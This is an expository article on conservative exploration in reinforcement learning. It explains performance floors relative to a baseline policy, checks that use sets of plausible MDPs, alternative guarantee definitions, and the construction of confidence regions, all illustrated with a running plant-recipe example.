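# Conservative exploration with sets of plausible Markov decision processes, and where it stops working

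## Learning a better policy without falling below the current one

Conservative exploration is a branch of reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn by trial and error to make sequences of decisions. It deals with programs that experiment on a live system but must perform nearly as well as the existing rule the whole time they are learning. That rule might be a shop's policy for reordering stock, a hospital's protocol for choosing among drugs, or a chemical plant's standard recipe. Such rules work acceptably but can probably be improved. Finding a better one means trying alternatives on real customers, patients or batches, and some alternatives will turn out worse.

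*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) describes the manager of a fictional company who suspects that a different landing page would bring in more revenue but cannot afford to lose more than 10% of current revenue at any point. The manager could cap the loss by running an ordinary A/B test on a tenth of the traffic. But if the best page is only slightly better than the next best, the test takes very long to find it, and stopping early gives up part of the gain. The company's own records are not enough to identify the best page either, because they come from the current strategy. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) points out that such data may give accurate reward estimates for only a limited range of actions, so the manager has to try the others to learn their rewards.

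### States, actions, policies and regret

Researchers model such a system as a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the system is in some state and the learner takes an action. In a medical example from *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026), the state is the patient's condition and the action is the choice of medication. The action earns a reward and moves the system to a new state at random. The probabilities of each possible next state, called transition probabilities, depend only on the current state and action. An episode is one complete run, such as a course of treatment, and the horizon is the number of steps in it.

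A policy specifies which action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action. Its value is the total reward it earns in an episode, on average. Regret is the total reward lost over all episodes so far compared with running the best policy from the start.

In symbols, an episodic MDP has a set of states $\mathcal S$, a set of actions $\mathcal A$, a horizon $H$, a starting state $s_1$, rewards $r_h(s,a)$ and transition probabilities $p_h(s' \mid s,a)$, where $h$ counts the steps. A policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$ with probability $\pi_h(a \mid s)$. Its value is

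$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h(s_h,a_h)\right],$$

and if $V^{\star}$ is the highest value any policy can reach and $\pi_k$ is the policy the learner runs in episode $k$, the regret after $K$ episodes is

$$R(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(V^{\star} - V^{\pi_k}\right).$$

The learner is given the states and actions, but not the transition probabilities and often not the rewards. It also has a baseline policy $\pi_b$, the acceptable policy already in use. Running the baseline forever would be safe, but its regret would grow in proportion to the number of episodes, so theorists look for learners whose regret grows more slowly.

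A small example makes the definitions concrete. A plant makes one batch per episode. The usual recipe earns 0.6 on average, a figure the plant knows from long records. A new recipe, the new action, leads to one of three outcomes: a fine batch worth 1.0, a mediocre one worth 0.4 or a spoiled one worth 0. Nobody knows the probabilities $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ of these outcomes. The horizon is two steps, one to pick the recipe and one to sell whatever comes out. A policy that always picks the new recipe has the value

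$$V^{\text{new}} = 1.0\,p_1 + 0.4\,p_2 + 0\,p_3 .$$

If the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the new recipe is worth 0.72, and every batch made the old way adds 0.12 to the regret. If they are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the new recipe is worth 0.40, and every batch made the new way adds 0.20. The manager will give up at most a tenth of what the baseline earns. This fraction is the conservative level, $\alpha = 0.1$, so the floor, the lowest average value allowed, is $(1-0.1) \times 0.6 = 0.54$.

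### Why ordinary exploration does badly at first

Many of the algorithms with the best regret guarantees explore by optimism. They estimate how good each policy could be, given the data so far, and follow the one with the highest possible value. Either that policy is good, or the learner finds out that it isn't and lowers its estimate.

In the plant, an optimistic learner can fall below the floor from the first batch. The untried recipe's value could be anywhere from 0 to 1.0, so the learner assumes 1.0, which is above 0.6, and keeps using the new recipe until the data pull that best case below 0.6. If the true value is 0.40, these batches average 0.14 below the floor. With two recipes this soon ends, but an environment with hundreds of states has many more untried combinations of state and action to explore. Low regret doesn't prevent these early losses, because regret adds up losses over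 the whole run, and heavy losses in the first month are a small part of the total after ten years.

Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect in a simulated warehouse with room for six items. The baseline, a simple restocking rule, earned an average of 0.565 per step, about 6% less than the best possible policy's 0.603. A standard optimistic learner violated the conservative constraint a significant number of times in the first 15,000 of 70,000 steps, especially when the permitted loss was small. The version with a safety check never violated it. Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2026), in *Conservative Dueling Bandits*, found a similar pattern with learners that see only which of two options a user prefers. Without a check, these learners violated the constraint in the early rounds in nearly all the settings tested.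 Both results come from synthetic problems, so the frequencies mean little outside them. But the violations happened because the learners were optimistic about untried actions, and an optimistic learner would have the same reason to try such actions in a real system.

### Bounding the value of a policy before running it

The natural remedy is to run a new policy only if it first passes a check. A policy's value is the average result of running it, but the learner has never run the new policy and has only data collected by other policies. Estimating the value from such data is called off-policy evaluation. For a safety check, the learner also needs a lower bound on the value that holds with high probability, because an estimate that is right on average will be too high about half the time.

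Such a bound is possible because the environment's transition probabilities do not depend on the policy. Suppose a shop has often ordered three items when it had one left in stock, and has recorded what followed. Those records help it evaluate any policy that orders three items at that stock level, whatever the policy does at other levels. A learner can therefore estimate the transitions for each state and action separately, then combine the estimates to forecast the results of a policy that puts those actions together in a new way. Chen and colleagues call this approach model-based, in contrast to model-free methods, which learn values or policies from data without estimating transition probabilities.

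*Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues, 2023) gives a compact description of the model-based method. At the start of each episode $k$, the learner takes four steps.

1. Build the plausible set. The learner computes a confidence interval for every reward and every transition probability. The plausible set $\mathcal M_k$ consists of all MDPs whose numbers lie inside these intervals. The intervals are wide enough that the true environment $M^{\star}$ belongs to the set with high probability.
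2. Take the optimistic policy. This is the policy $\pi_k$ with the highest value in the most favourable MDP of the set, the solution of $\max_{\pi}\max_{M \in \mathcal M_k} V^{\pi}(M)$.
3. Compute its pessimistic value. The learner keeps the policy fixed and looks for the MDP in the set that treats it worst: $\underline V^{\pi_k} = \min_{M \in \mathcal M_k} V^{\pi_k}(M)$.
4. Run it or fall back. The learner adds this pessimistic value to what it can already count on from earlier episodes. If the total reaches $(1-\alpha)\,k\,V^{\pi_b}$, the floor multiplied by the number of episodes, it runs the optimistic policy. Otherwise it runs the baseline.

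(Step 4 applies the floor to the running total, which is one of several possible guarantees.)

One set serves both purposes. The most favourable member says what is worth trying and the least favourable member says whether the learner may try it. If the true environment is in the set, then for every policy $\pi$

$$\min_{M \in \mathcal M_k} V^{\pi}(M) \;\le\; V^{\pi}(M^{\star}) \;\le\; \max_{M \in \mathcal M_k} V^{\pi}(M).$$

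The inequality holds for all policies at once because the statistical claim behind it is about the environment. The learner can therefore use the data to choose a promising policy and still rely on the lower bound for that policy. Confidence intervals computed separately for each policy would need a correction for having picked the most promising one. But because the learner uses the same set to decide what to try and what is safe, it may be wrong about both if the set doesn't contain the true environment.

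In the plant, before any trial, the optimistic value of the new recipe is 1.0 and its pessimistic value is 0. The optimistic value favors trying the recipe, but the pessimistic value is too low to allow it, so the learner makes a batch the usual way. Usual batches provide no information about the new recipe, so its range stays between 0 and 1.0 however many the learner makes. But each one adds $0.6 - 0.54 = 0.06$ to the budget, the reward accumulated above the floor, which later exploration may use.

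This approach depends on a set of plausible Markov decision processes that is likely enough to contain the true one and small enough to be useful. According to Daoudi and colleagues, a provably good model is available only in restricted cases, such as small finite environments. For control problems with continuous states and actions, the overview *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) still lists exploration that is simultaneously stable, safe and efficient as an open problem.

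### From bandits to MDPs

The method began with bandits, decision problems without changing states. In each round, a learner picks one of several actions, or arms, and receives a random reward. The choice has no effect on later rounds. Wu and colleagues knew of no earlier work in safe reinforcement learning that maintained a constraint on the reward during learning. Existing constraints instead restricted which policies were acceptable.

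Wu and colleagues' algorithm computes a confidence interval for the average reward of each arm and proposes the arm with the highest upper limit. It then adds up the lower limits for all plays so far and the proposed one, and plays the proposed arm only if the total stays above the required share of the baseline's reward. They compared this with a cruder plan that plays the baseline until enough reward has accumulated that no later loss could break the requirement, then explores without checking. The crude plan multiplies the worst-case regret by a factor of order $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$, where $\mu_0$ is the baseline's average reward. Checking before each play only adds a term to the regret, and they proved that no algorithm can avoid an added term of roughly that size in the worst case.

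Kazerouni and colleagues extended the idea to problems such as choosing advertisements, where the expected reward is a weighted sum of known features of the visitor and the advertisement, and the weights are unknown. The learner keeps a set of weights consistent with its data and uses this set twice. It finds the action that looks best under the most favourable weights in the set, then plays that action only if the constraint would hold under the least favourable ones. With high probability, the set contains the true weights in every round, so the constraint also holds in every round.

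The test requires the learner to observe rewards. Deb and colleagues showed that when users only say which of two options they prefer, applying the test unchanged can produce regret that grows in proportion to time. Comparisons reveal only differences in quality, so a lower bound on total reward may stay loose however much data the learner collects.

Garcelon and colleagues gave the first analysis of conservative exploration in MDPs, with one algorithm for continuing problems (CUCRL2) and one for episodic ones (CUCB-VI). MDPs are harder than bandits because an action affects later states as well as the immediate reward. An action can look safe by its immediate reward and still leave the system in a state from which recovery is slow. For example, a shop that stops ordering saves the cost of ordering this month but has empty shelves the next. Going back to the baseline may not help straight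 away, because the baseline now has to start from a state it would never have reached by itself. So although every round of the baseline adds to the budget in a bandit, it may not in a continuing MDP.

Episodes remove much of this difficulty. Each one starts afresh, and a policy's value over a whole episode already includes any trouble that its early actions cause later. Garcelon and colleagues therefore describe the episodic case as much simpler and close to the bandit case. Treating each policy as an arm and testing it separately is still impractical, because with 10 states, 3 actions and 5 steps there are $3^{50}$ (about $7 \times 10^{23}$) policies that choose one action for each state at each step. Estimating the environment once and using that estimate to evaluate any policy avoids these separate tests.

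### A floor on reward is not a limit on cost

Related research studies constrained MDPs, where the constraint usually concerns a separate cost signal. For example, a hospital might maximise recovery while keeping the expected toxicity of its treatments below a limit. The policy with the best recovery rate may exceed that limit, in which case the hospital must use another one, however much it learns. Daoudi and colleagues note that a constrained MDP restricts which policy counts as optimal, while conservative exploration restricts the learning process. In conservative exploration, the best policy always meets the performance floor because, by definition, it earns at least as much as the baseline.

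Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, classify conservative exploration as a special case of constrained MDPs instead. Formally, this works when the floor applies to each episode separately, since one can define the cost as the negative of the reward. But the special case is easier. In their comparison, general algorithms for constrained MDPs that start from a safe baseline have regret bounds multiplied by $1/\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the distance between the baseline's value and the floor. In the plant, $\kappa$ is 0.06, so the factor is about 17. Algorithms built for the conservative problem have an added term in their regret bounds instead of this factor.

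The separate cost signal can limit harms that the reward leaves out, which a floor on reward cannot do. If the hospital's reward measures recovery but not side effects, a new policy can stay above the floor in every episode and still harm patients.

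## Choosing what the learner must guarantee

"Nearly as well as the baseline" can mean several things, and the meaning chosen determines which experiments the learner may run. Safe reinforcement learning has no standard definition. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) say the field is hard to understand because its constraints are diverse and researchers have done little to explore how they relate. Garcelon and colleagues compared four conditions for conservative exploration, starting with the harder case of a continuing task, such as running a shop, that never resets.

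### Four conditions for a continuing task

One option is to compare long-run averages. The gain $g^{\pi}$ of a policy is the average reward per step that it would earn if it ran forever. If $\pi_i$ is the policy in use at step $i$, the condition is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{t} g^{\pi_i} \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\,t\,g^{\pi_b} \quad \text{for every } t .$$

But a policy may take a long time to reach its long-run average. Suppose a restocking policy earns nothing for 200 steps while it rebuilds the inventory, and 0.6 per step from then on. Its gain is still 0.6, so it satisfies the condition against any baseline with the same gain. Garcelon and colleagues rejected the condition because a learner could satisfy it while performing poorly.

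A stricter condition compares the rewards the learner actually receives, $r_i$, with those the baseline would have received, $r_i^b$:

$$r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_t \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\left(r_1^b + r_2^b + \dots + r_t^b\right) \quad \text{for every } t .$$

A manager would probably ask for a guarantee on the total reward actually collected. Garcelon and colleagues call this impossible, because even the best policy can fall short through bad luck. In the plant, a new recipe worth 0.72 per batch on average still spoils one batch in ten, and if the first batch spoils, the total at that point is 0. Allowing for luck would require a slack of order $\sqrt{t}$, so the permitted shortfall would keep growing over time.

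In some bandits, the learner can guarantee with certainty the reward it actually receives. Du, Wang and Huang (2020) show this in *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* for the case where the default arm pays a known constant amount and no arm pays less than zero. Their learner makes a trial only if its total would still meet the requirement when the trial paid nothing. If every usual batch in the plant earned exactly 0.6, nine of them would earn 5.4, which is also the floor for ten batches. The tenth could then be a trial, whatever it earned. The default reward may vary, provided that it stays within a known range above zero. Wu and colleagues had used a similar rule for bandits in which an adversary sets the other arms' rewards. Both rules depend on a default with a guaranteed minimum reward. In a general MDP the baseline's rewards and transitions are random, so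 the learner may have no such option.

Averaging removes the luck. The third condition takes the expectation over everything that could happen, including all the ways the learning itself could have gone:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathfrak A}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{t} r_i \,\middle|\, s_1\right] \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{t} r_i \,\middle|\, s_1\right] \quad \text{for every } t ,$$

where $\mathfrak A$ is the learning algorithm. The learner cannot estimate the left-hand side from its data, because it lives through only one run. It could build a model of the environment and replay its own learning in the model many times. Apart from the computing cost, the error of such a forecast is roughly the number of steps times the error of the model, and the model does not improve fast enough to stop that product from growing.

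In bandits, Wu and colleagues avoid the estimation. They meet the condition on the full expectation by imposing a slightly stricter one that holds with probability $1-\delta$, using $\alpha' = (\alpha-\delta)/(1-\delta)$ in place of $\alpha$. Rewards are never negative, so even if the runs that fail earn nothing, the average is at least $(1-\delta)(1-\alpha') = 1-\alpha$ times the baseline's. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.001$, $\alpha'$ is about 0.0991.

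The condition that Garcelon and colleagues adopted averages over the environment but not over the learning. Let $\mu_t = (\pi_1,\dots,\pi_t)$ be the sequence of policies the learner has actually chosen. The condition treats this sequence as if someone had fixed it in advance:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{t} r_i \,\middle|\, s_1, \mu_t\right] \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{t} r_i \,\middle|\, s_1, \pi_b\right] \quad \text{for every } t .$$

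This condition counts the rewards collected on the way to the long-run average, is not violated just because of an unlucky draw, and can be checked by the learner with data from a single run. It also suits a manager who will run the learner only once, because it concerns the policies that this manager's customers met. A condition on the full expectation would allow heavy losses in some runs if other runs made up for them. Because the policies the learner chooses depend on random data, it can guarantee the condition only with high probability.

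### The condition for episodes

With episodes, the adopted condition becomes a comparison of sums of values. If the learner runs policy $\pi_j$ in episode $j$, it must ensure that

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} V^{\pi_j} \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\,k\,V^{\pi_b} \quad \text{for every } k .$$

The budget is the left-hand side minus the right-hand side, so the condition requires that the budget never be negative. *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses the same inequality for bandits by treating a bandit as an MDP with one state and one step.

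### A running total or every single episode

The condition on sums is cumulative, so good episodes can offset bad ones. In the plant, 100 usual batches are worth 60 in total and the floor is 54, which leaves a budget of 6. Each worthless batch uses 0.54 of it, and $6/0.54 \approx 11.1$, so the learner may follow the 100 usual batches with 11 worthless ones in a row. The total is then 60 over 111 batches, just above the required 59.94.

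For revenue this is often acceptable. Money from one week can cover the bills of another, and the company in this example earns 9.9% less than it would have with the usual recipe, which is within the limit the manager set. The budget is only the part of the permitted loss that the learner has not yet used. It is not extra cash, because the first 100 batches earned exactly what they would have earned anyway.

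The same arithmetic looks different when an episode is a person. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, object that a cumulative condition lets the learner concentrate its exploration on single episodes, which may be individual patients or students. A hundred patients who received the standard treatment do nothing for the eleven who received a useless one. Li and colleagues make the same point about a robot that is learning to walk, since a good average over many walks does not protect it from damage during one of them. They require instead that

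$$\mathbb{P}\left[V^{\pi_k} \ge \gamma \ \text{ for every } k \le K\right] \;\ge\; 1-\delta ,$$

where $\gamma$ is a fixed floor below the baseline's value and $K$ is the number of episodes. If $\gamma$ equals $(1-\alpha)V^{\pi_b}$, any learner that meets this condition also meets the cumulative one, but the reverse is false. The price is that the learner can no longer save up. However many usual batches the plant has made, a policy that always picks the untried recipe has a pessimistic value of 0 and fails, so methods for this condition, such as Li and colleagues' StepMix, have to explore within the allowance of each episode.

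Other methods set a floor for every decision. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) requires the expected reward in each round to be at least $(1-\alpha)$ times the baseline's reward in that round. For MDPs, Xu and colleagues limit the shortfall that builds up within an episode. At each step they compare the chosen action with what the baseline would have done from the same state. They add up the expected losses and ignore the gains, so a good decision late in a treatment cannot offset a bad one early on. This sum must stay below a limit $\eta$. To make exploration possible, they assume that no single exploratory action causes a loss of more than $\eta/2$. This assumption may be reasonable for a small change of dose, but it excludes any treatment that could do serious harm in one step.

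Some managers need less than the cumulative condition. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, consider the condition often too strict in practice when it applies at every step, so they enforce it only at checkpoints, for instance every few days. The learner may fall behind between checkpoints if it recovers by the next one. Their regret bound approaches that of an unconstrained learner as the checkpoints become rarer. Wu and colleagues found a similar benefit in simulations, where an algorithm that had to meet the condition only at the end had very low regret but violated the condition early on. However, their worst-case lower bound on regret holds even for a learner that must satisfy the condition only in the last round.

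### How much the learner may lose

The conservative level $\alpha$ determines how quickly the learner can explore. Each baseline episode adds $\alpha V^{\pi_b}$ to the budget and a worthless episode removes $(1-\alpha)V^{\pi_b}$, so the learner needs $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ baseline episodes for each trial that might earn nothing, which is 9 at $\alpha = 0.1$, 19 at 0.05 and 99 at 0.01. If $\alpha$ is so small that the whole run allows only a handful of such trials, the learner can hardly learn anything.

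Yang and colleagues proved that any conservative learner must, in the worst case, accept extra regret in proportion to

$$\frac{\Delta_0}{\alpha V^{\pi_b}\left(\alpha V^{\pi_b}+\Delta_0\right)},$$

where $\Delta_0$ is the gap between the best policy's value and the baseline's. If the new recipe is worth 0.72, the gap is 0.12, and halving $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.05 multiplies this expression by 2.4. The extra regret is small when the baseline is already close to the best policy, because running it then costs little.

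The effect of a percentage guarantee also depends on where the reward scale has its zero. Suppose the plant's figures are revenue and the materials for each batch cost 0.5. The usual recipe then makes a profit of 0.1, and a batch at the floor of 0.54 makes 0.04, so the manager who agreed to lose a tenth of revenue has accepted a 60% loss of profit. A fixed floor $\gamma$ avoids this problem because the manager has to name the lowest acceptable figure.

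### What the baseline earns

Most papers assume the learner knows the baseline's value, which appears on the right-hand side of the condition. Kazerouni and colleagues justify this by noting that a company has a lot of data about its current strategy. Where the data are poor, the learner can estimate the value as it goes. Wu and colleagues showed that this doesn't change the order of the regret in bandits, and Yang and colleagues found that the difference is also a constant factor in tabular MDPs.

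The penalty can be this small because the unknown value appears on both sides of the comparison. Suppose the plant knows only that the usual recipe is worth between 0.57 and 0.63. Each usual batch then adds a tenth of its true value to the budget, which is at least 0.057. A learner that estimates the two sides separately counts each batch as worth only 0.57 but requires $0.9 \times 0.63 = 0.567$, so it adds just 0.003. Garcelon and colleagues' algorithm for continuing tasks uses separate low and high estimates when the baseline's value is unknown, and they describe this approach as very pessimistic.

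Li and colleagues use a fixed number as the floor, so they don't need a figure for the baseline's performance, but someone still has to choose a floor that the baseline exceeds. They also cover the case where the baseline policy is unknown and the learner has only records of its behaviour. If there are enough records, the learner can first extract an approximately safe policy from them.

Xu and colleagues question whether the baseline should stay fixed. They argue that once the data show that a treatment works well, the learner should give the next patient that treatment or one only slightly worse. A fixed baseline would let the learner keep giving patients treatments that there is already good reason to think inferior, as long as they beat the minimum set by the old protocol. Xu and colleagues therefore re-estimate the baseline from all the data after each episode, so the standard rises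 as the learner improves.

### What the guarantee leaves uncovered

The probability $1-\delta$ normally applies to the whole run. With $\delta = 0.05$, the learner has at least a 95% chance of never breaking the condition, however many episodes it runs. In the remaining runs, the guarantee puts no limit on the loss. A chain that starts a separate learner in each of 100 shops could therefore see up to five failures on average. It can choose a smaller $\delta$, but Du and colleagues point out that regret then rises in proportion to $\ln(1/\delta)$. They also note that a start-up in debt may not want to accept any chance of failure. $\delta$ also does not cover mistakes in the model. If customers' habits change halfway through, old data may put the true environment outside the plausible set far more often than the calculation allows.

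Even when the guarantee holds, it applies to values, which are averages. The good version of the plant's new recipe is worth 0.72 and meets every condition above on value, including a floor on each episode's value, yet it spoils a tenth of the batches. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives a similar example with a separate safety cost. A policy with a cost of 0 in 90 episodes and 100 in the other 10 has an average cost of 10, which is within a budget of 25, although one episode in ten has a cost four times the budget.

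Tetteh and Fleming also measured how large such tails are. They trained five standard safe-learning algorithms on simulated navigation tasks and ran each final policy for 100 episodes. The ten worst episodes had an average cost between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Most of these policies also exceeded the budget on average, so checking the average would have been enough to reject them. One algorithm met the budget with an average cost of 19, but the worst tenth of its episodes averaged 139, and it earned only about a ninth of the reward of the best policies on that task. In navigation with many hazards, the reward collapsed before the tail came within budget, whether the penalty was on cost or on the tail itself. In simulated running tasks, several methods controlled the tail without losing the reward. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the tail can be controlled where a policy can reliably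 produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding.

A limit on every outcome requires a different kind of policy from a limit on expected cost. According to *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023), policies that are optimal under an expected-cost limit can arbitrarily far exceed a limit that must hold at every moment. A good policy for the stricter limit must track the cost so far, because otherwise it will either be too cautious or risk exceeding the limit. *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior* (2023) guarantees that the learner's cost stays within a limit set relative to an existing policy's cost, at every step of every episode, by restricting how far the learner's actions may differ from that policy's. To apply this restriction, the learner must know certain parameters of the environment from the start.

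## Building the set of plausible environments

Nearly all of these guarantees need a lower bound on the value of policies the learner has not yet run, and the learner gets that bound from the plausible set. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) describes a way to build such a set for UCRL2, an optimistic learner for continuing tasks that is not required to keep its performance above a floor. Garcelon and colleagues adopted the construction for CUCRL2, their conservative version of UCRL2.

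### From counts to a set

The learner goes through four steps.

1. Count visits. For each state $s$ and action $a$, let $N(s,a)$ be the number of times the learner has taken that action in that state, and $N(s,a,s')$ the number of times state $s'$ came next.
2. Form estimates. The empirical transition frequency is $\hat p(s' \mid s,a) = N(s,a,s')/\max\{1,N(s,a)\}$, and the empirical reward $\hat r(s,a)$ is the average reward received for that pair.
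3. Allow for error. The learner puts an interval around each reward and a region around each transition distribution:

$$|\tilde r(s,a)-\hat r(s,a)| \le d_r(s,a), \qquad \sum_{s'} |\tilde p(s' \mid s,a)-\hat p(s' \mid s,a)| \le d_p(s,a).$$

4. Collect everything that fits, meaning every MDP with the same states and actions whose rewards $\tilde r$ and transition probabilities $\tilde p$ satisfy these inequalities for all pairs.

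CUCRL2 counts every step, including those it takes under the baseline. But it learns nothing about one state-action pair from visits to another, so it can't learn about the new recipe from the plant's usual batches.

The limits for different pairs are also independent, so one member of the set has the least favourable probabilities for every pair at once. Estimation errors in a real shop would rarely all be so unfavourable together. Independent limits therefore make the set more pessimistic, but they also make planning much easier, because the learner can look for the best and worst cases one pair at a time.

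UCRL2 rebuilds the set only when the visit count for some state-action pair has doubled since the last rebuild. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, this happens at most $SA\log_2(8T/SA)$ times in $T$ steps. For seven states, seven actions and 70,000 steps, the limit is about 660 rebuilds.

Planning with a set of MDPs is older than UCRL2. Givan, Leach and Dean (1997), in *Bounded Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, defined a bounded-parameter MDP as the set of all MDPs whose rewards and transition probabilities lie between given upper and lower bounds. They wanted to represent uncertainty about these numbers and to simplify large problems by merging similar states, with bounds wide enough to cover the differences between them. A policy then has an interval of values in each state, and they gave a procedure that finds the narrowest interval containing the policy's value in every MDP in the set.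 The journal version, *Bounded-parameter Markov decision processes* (2000), describes these sets as an efficiently solvable special case of MDPs with imprecise parameters.

Givan and colleagues assumed the bounds were known. UCRL2, like a few learning algorithms shortly before it, calculates them from data, so the set contains the true environment with some probability, which depends on how large the learner makes $d_r$ and $d_p$.

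### Choosing the radius

UCRL2's region for the transitions is an L1 ball, which contains all distributions whose total absolute difference from the observed frequencies is at most a radius $r$. This difference is at most 2, which happens when two distributions have no outcome in common, so a ball with a radius of 2 or more excludes no distributions.

To choose the radius, Jaksch and colleagues use an inequality by Tsachy Weissman and colleagues. If each of $n$ independent trials has one of $m$ possible outcomes with probabilities $p$, then

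$$\mathbb{P}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{m}|\hat p_i - p_i| \ge r\right] \le (2^m-2)\,e^{-nr^2/2}.$$

The factor $2^m-2$ comes from counting events. The total difference between two distributions is twice the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one event. A new batch in the plant can be fine, mediocre or spoiled, so the six events to consider are these three and their opposites, such as "not spoiled". For each event, the observed frequency exceeds the true probability by $r/2$ or more with probability at most $e^{-nr^2/2}$, by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average. Adding the six bounds gives the result.

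Suppose the plant has now made 440 batches with the new recipe, of which 220 were fine, 132 mediocre and 88 spoiled. The frequencies are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the manager accepts a failure probability of 0.001, the radius solves $6e^{-440r^2/2} = 0.001$, so

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln 6000}{440}} \approx 0.199.$$

Rounding up to 0.2 is safe because a larger ball is at least as likely to contain the true probabilities. The bad version of the recipe, with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, is $0.3+0.2+0.1 = 0.6$ from the frequencies, so the plant can rule it out. The good version, with 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, is 0.2 away, on the edge of the ball. The radius is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trials, so halving it to 0.1 would take 1,760 batches.

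An ordinary confidence interval is enough for each mean reward. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of $n$ observed rewards between 0 and 1 differs from the true mean by $d$ or more with probability at most $2e^{-2nd^2}$. In the plant, the learner already knows what each kind of batch sells for, so only the transition probabilities are uncertain.

### Other shapes for the region

An L1 ball needs only one number per state-action pair, but it treats common and rare outcomes alike. It always allows some probability of a jump to any state, even one the learner has never seen. Jaksch and colleagues note that if some state is unreachable, UCRL2 keeps assuming that it has the highest possible reward and that every other state leads to it with a tiny probability, so the learner may never identify the best policy. A safety check assigns this probability to the worst state instead.

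Bernstein intervals avoid much of this. Each next state gets its own interval, whose width depends on the variance of the observations. One version is

$$|\tilde p_i - \hat p_i| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma_i^2\,\ell}{n}} + \frac{7\ell}{3(n-1)}, \qquad \ell = \ln\frac{4}{q},$$

where $\hat\sigma_i^2$ is the sample variance, close to $\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)$, and $q$ is the failure probability for that one interval. If an outcome has never occurred, the variance is zero and only the second term remains, which shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$. Intervals of this kind define a bounded-parameter MDP in the original sense. *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2019) uses them in a learner similar to UCRL2.

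A third option measures distance by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares distributions by the ratios of their probabilities:

$$\sum_i \hat p_i \ln\frac{\hat p_i}{\tilde p_i} \le \frac{\beta}{n}.$$

The left-hand side becomes infinite if $\tilde p_i$ is zero for an outcome that has occurred, so the region never includes an environment that rules out something the learner has already seen. An L1 ball can include such an environment. If one of the plant's first 20 batches spoils, the radius is still 0.93, so the ball includes distributions in which spoilage has zero probability.

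A simple counting argument gives a valid $\beta$. There are 97,461 ways to divide 440 batches among three outcomes, and each has probability at most $e^{-nD}$, where $D$ is its divergence from the true distribution. Setting $\beta = \ln(97{,}461/0.001) \approx 18.4$ keeps the failure probability below 0.001. More refined arguments give smaller values of $\beta$.

The table compares the three regions in the plant, each with a total failure probability of 0.001. The last two columns show the case where no batch has spoiled.

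| Region | Probability of a fine batch, after 220 in 440 | Highest probability of spoiling, after 0 in 440 | Highest probability of spoiling, after 0 in 44,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 ball | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Bernstein intervals | 0.35 to 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| Kullback-Leibler region | 0.36 to 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.0006 |

With three outcomes that are all fairly common, the L1 ball is the tightest region. Separate intervals and the Kullback-Leibler region are tighter for rare outcomes, which matters most when an environment has many states but each action leads to only a few of them. They also help when an unlikely outcome would be very harmful, since the pessimistic value then depends on the highest probability the region allows for that outcome. An L1 ball and separate intervals are about equally easy to plan with, while a Kullback-Leibler region requires the learner to solve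 an equation numerically for each state-action pair.

The learner can also use what it knows about the environment. In Garcelon and colleagues' warehouse, next month's stock can't exceed this month's stock plus the order. If that sum is 2, only three next states are possible, so Weissman's bound uses $m=3$ instead of $m=7$.

### Every pair and every moment at once

The figure of 0.199 holds for one pair after a number of trials fixed in advance, but the learner needs bounds that hold for all pairs and in every episode. A policy's value depends on many pairs, so a mistake about any of them can make the lower bound invalid. The learner also keeps rebuilding the set, and the budget adds up pessimistic values calculated in different episodes. If an earlier set missed the true environment, the budget may include reward the learner never earned, so the current total can be wrong even if the current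 set is right. With a 5% chance of a miss in each of 1,000 episodes, 50 sets would be wrong on average.

The usual remedy is a union bound. The probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the separate failure probabilities, so the learner makes each one small enough for the sum to stay below $\delta$. Zheng and Ratliff (2020), in *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning*, show this in a simple case, where the learner knows the transition probabilities but not the rewards or costs. Their example is a Mars rover that can predict its own movements but not how safe the ground is. They choose intervals so that the set at step $t$ excludes the true environment with probability at most $6\delta/(\pi^2t^2)$. Since $1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + \dots = \pi^2/6$, these probabilities sum to at most $\delta$, however long the rover runs.

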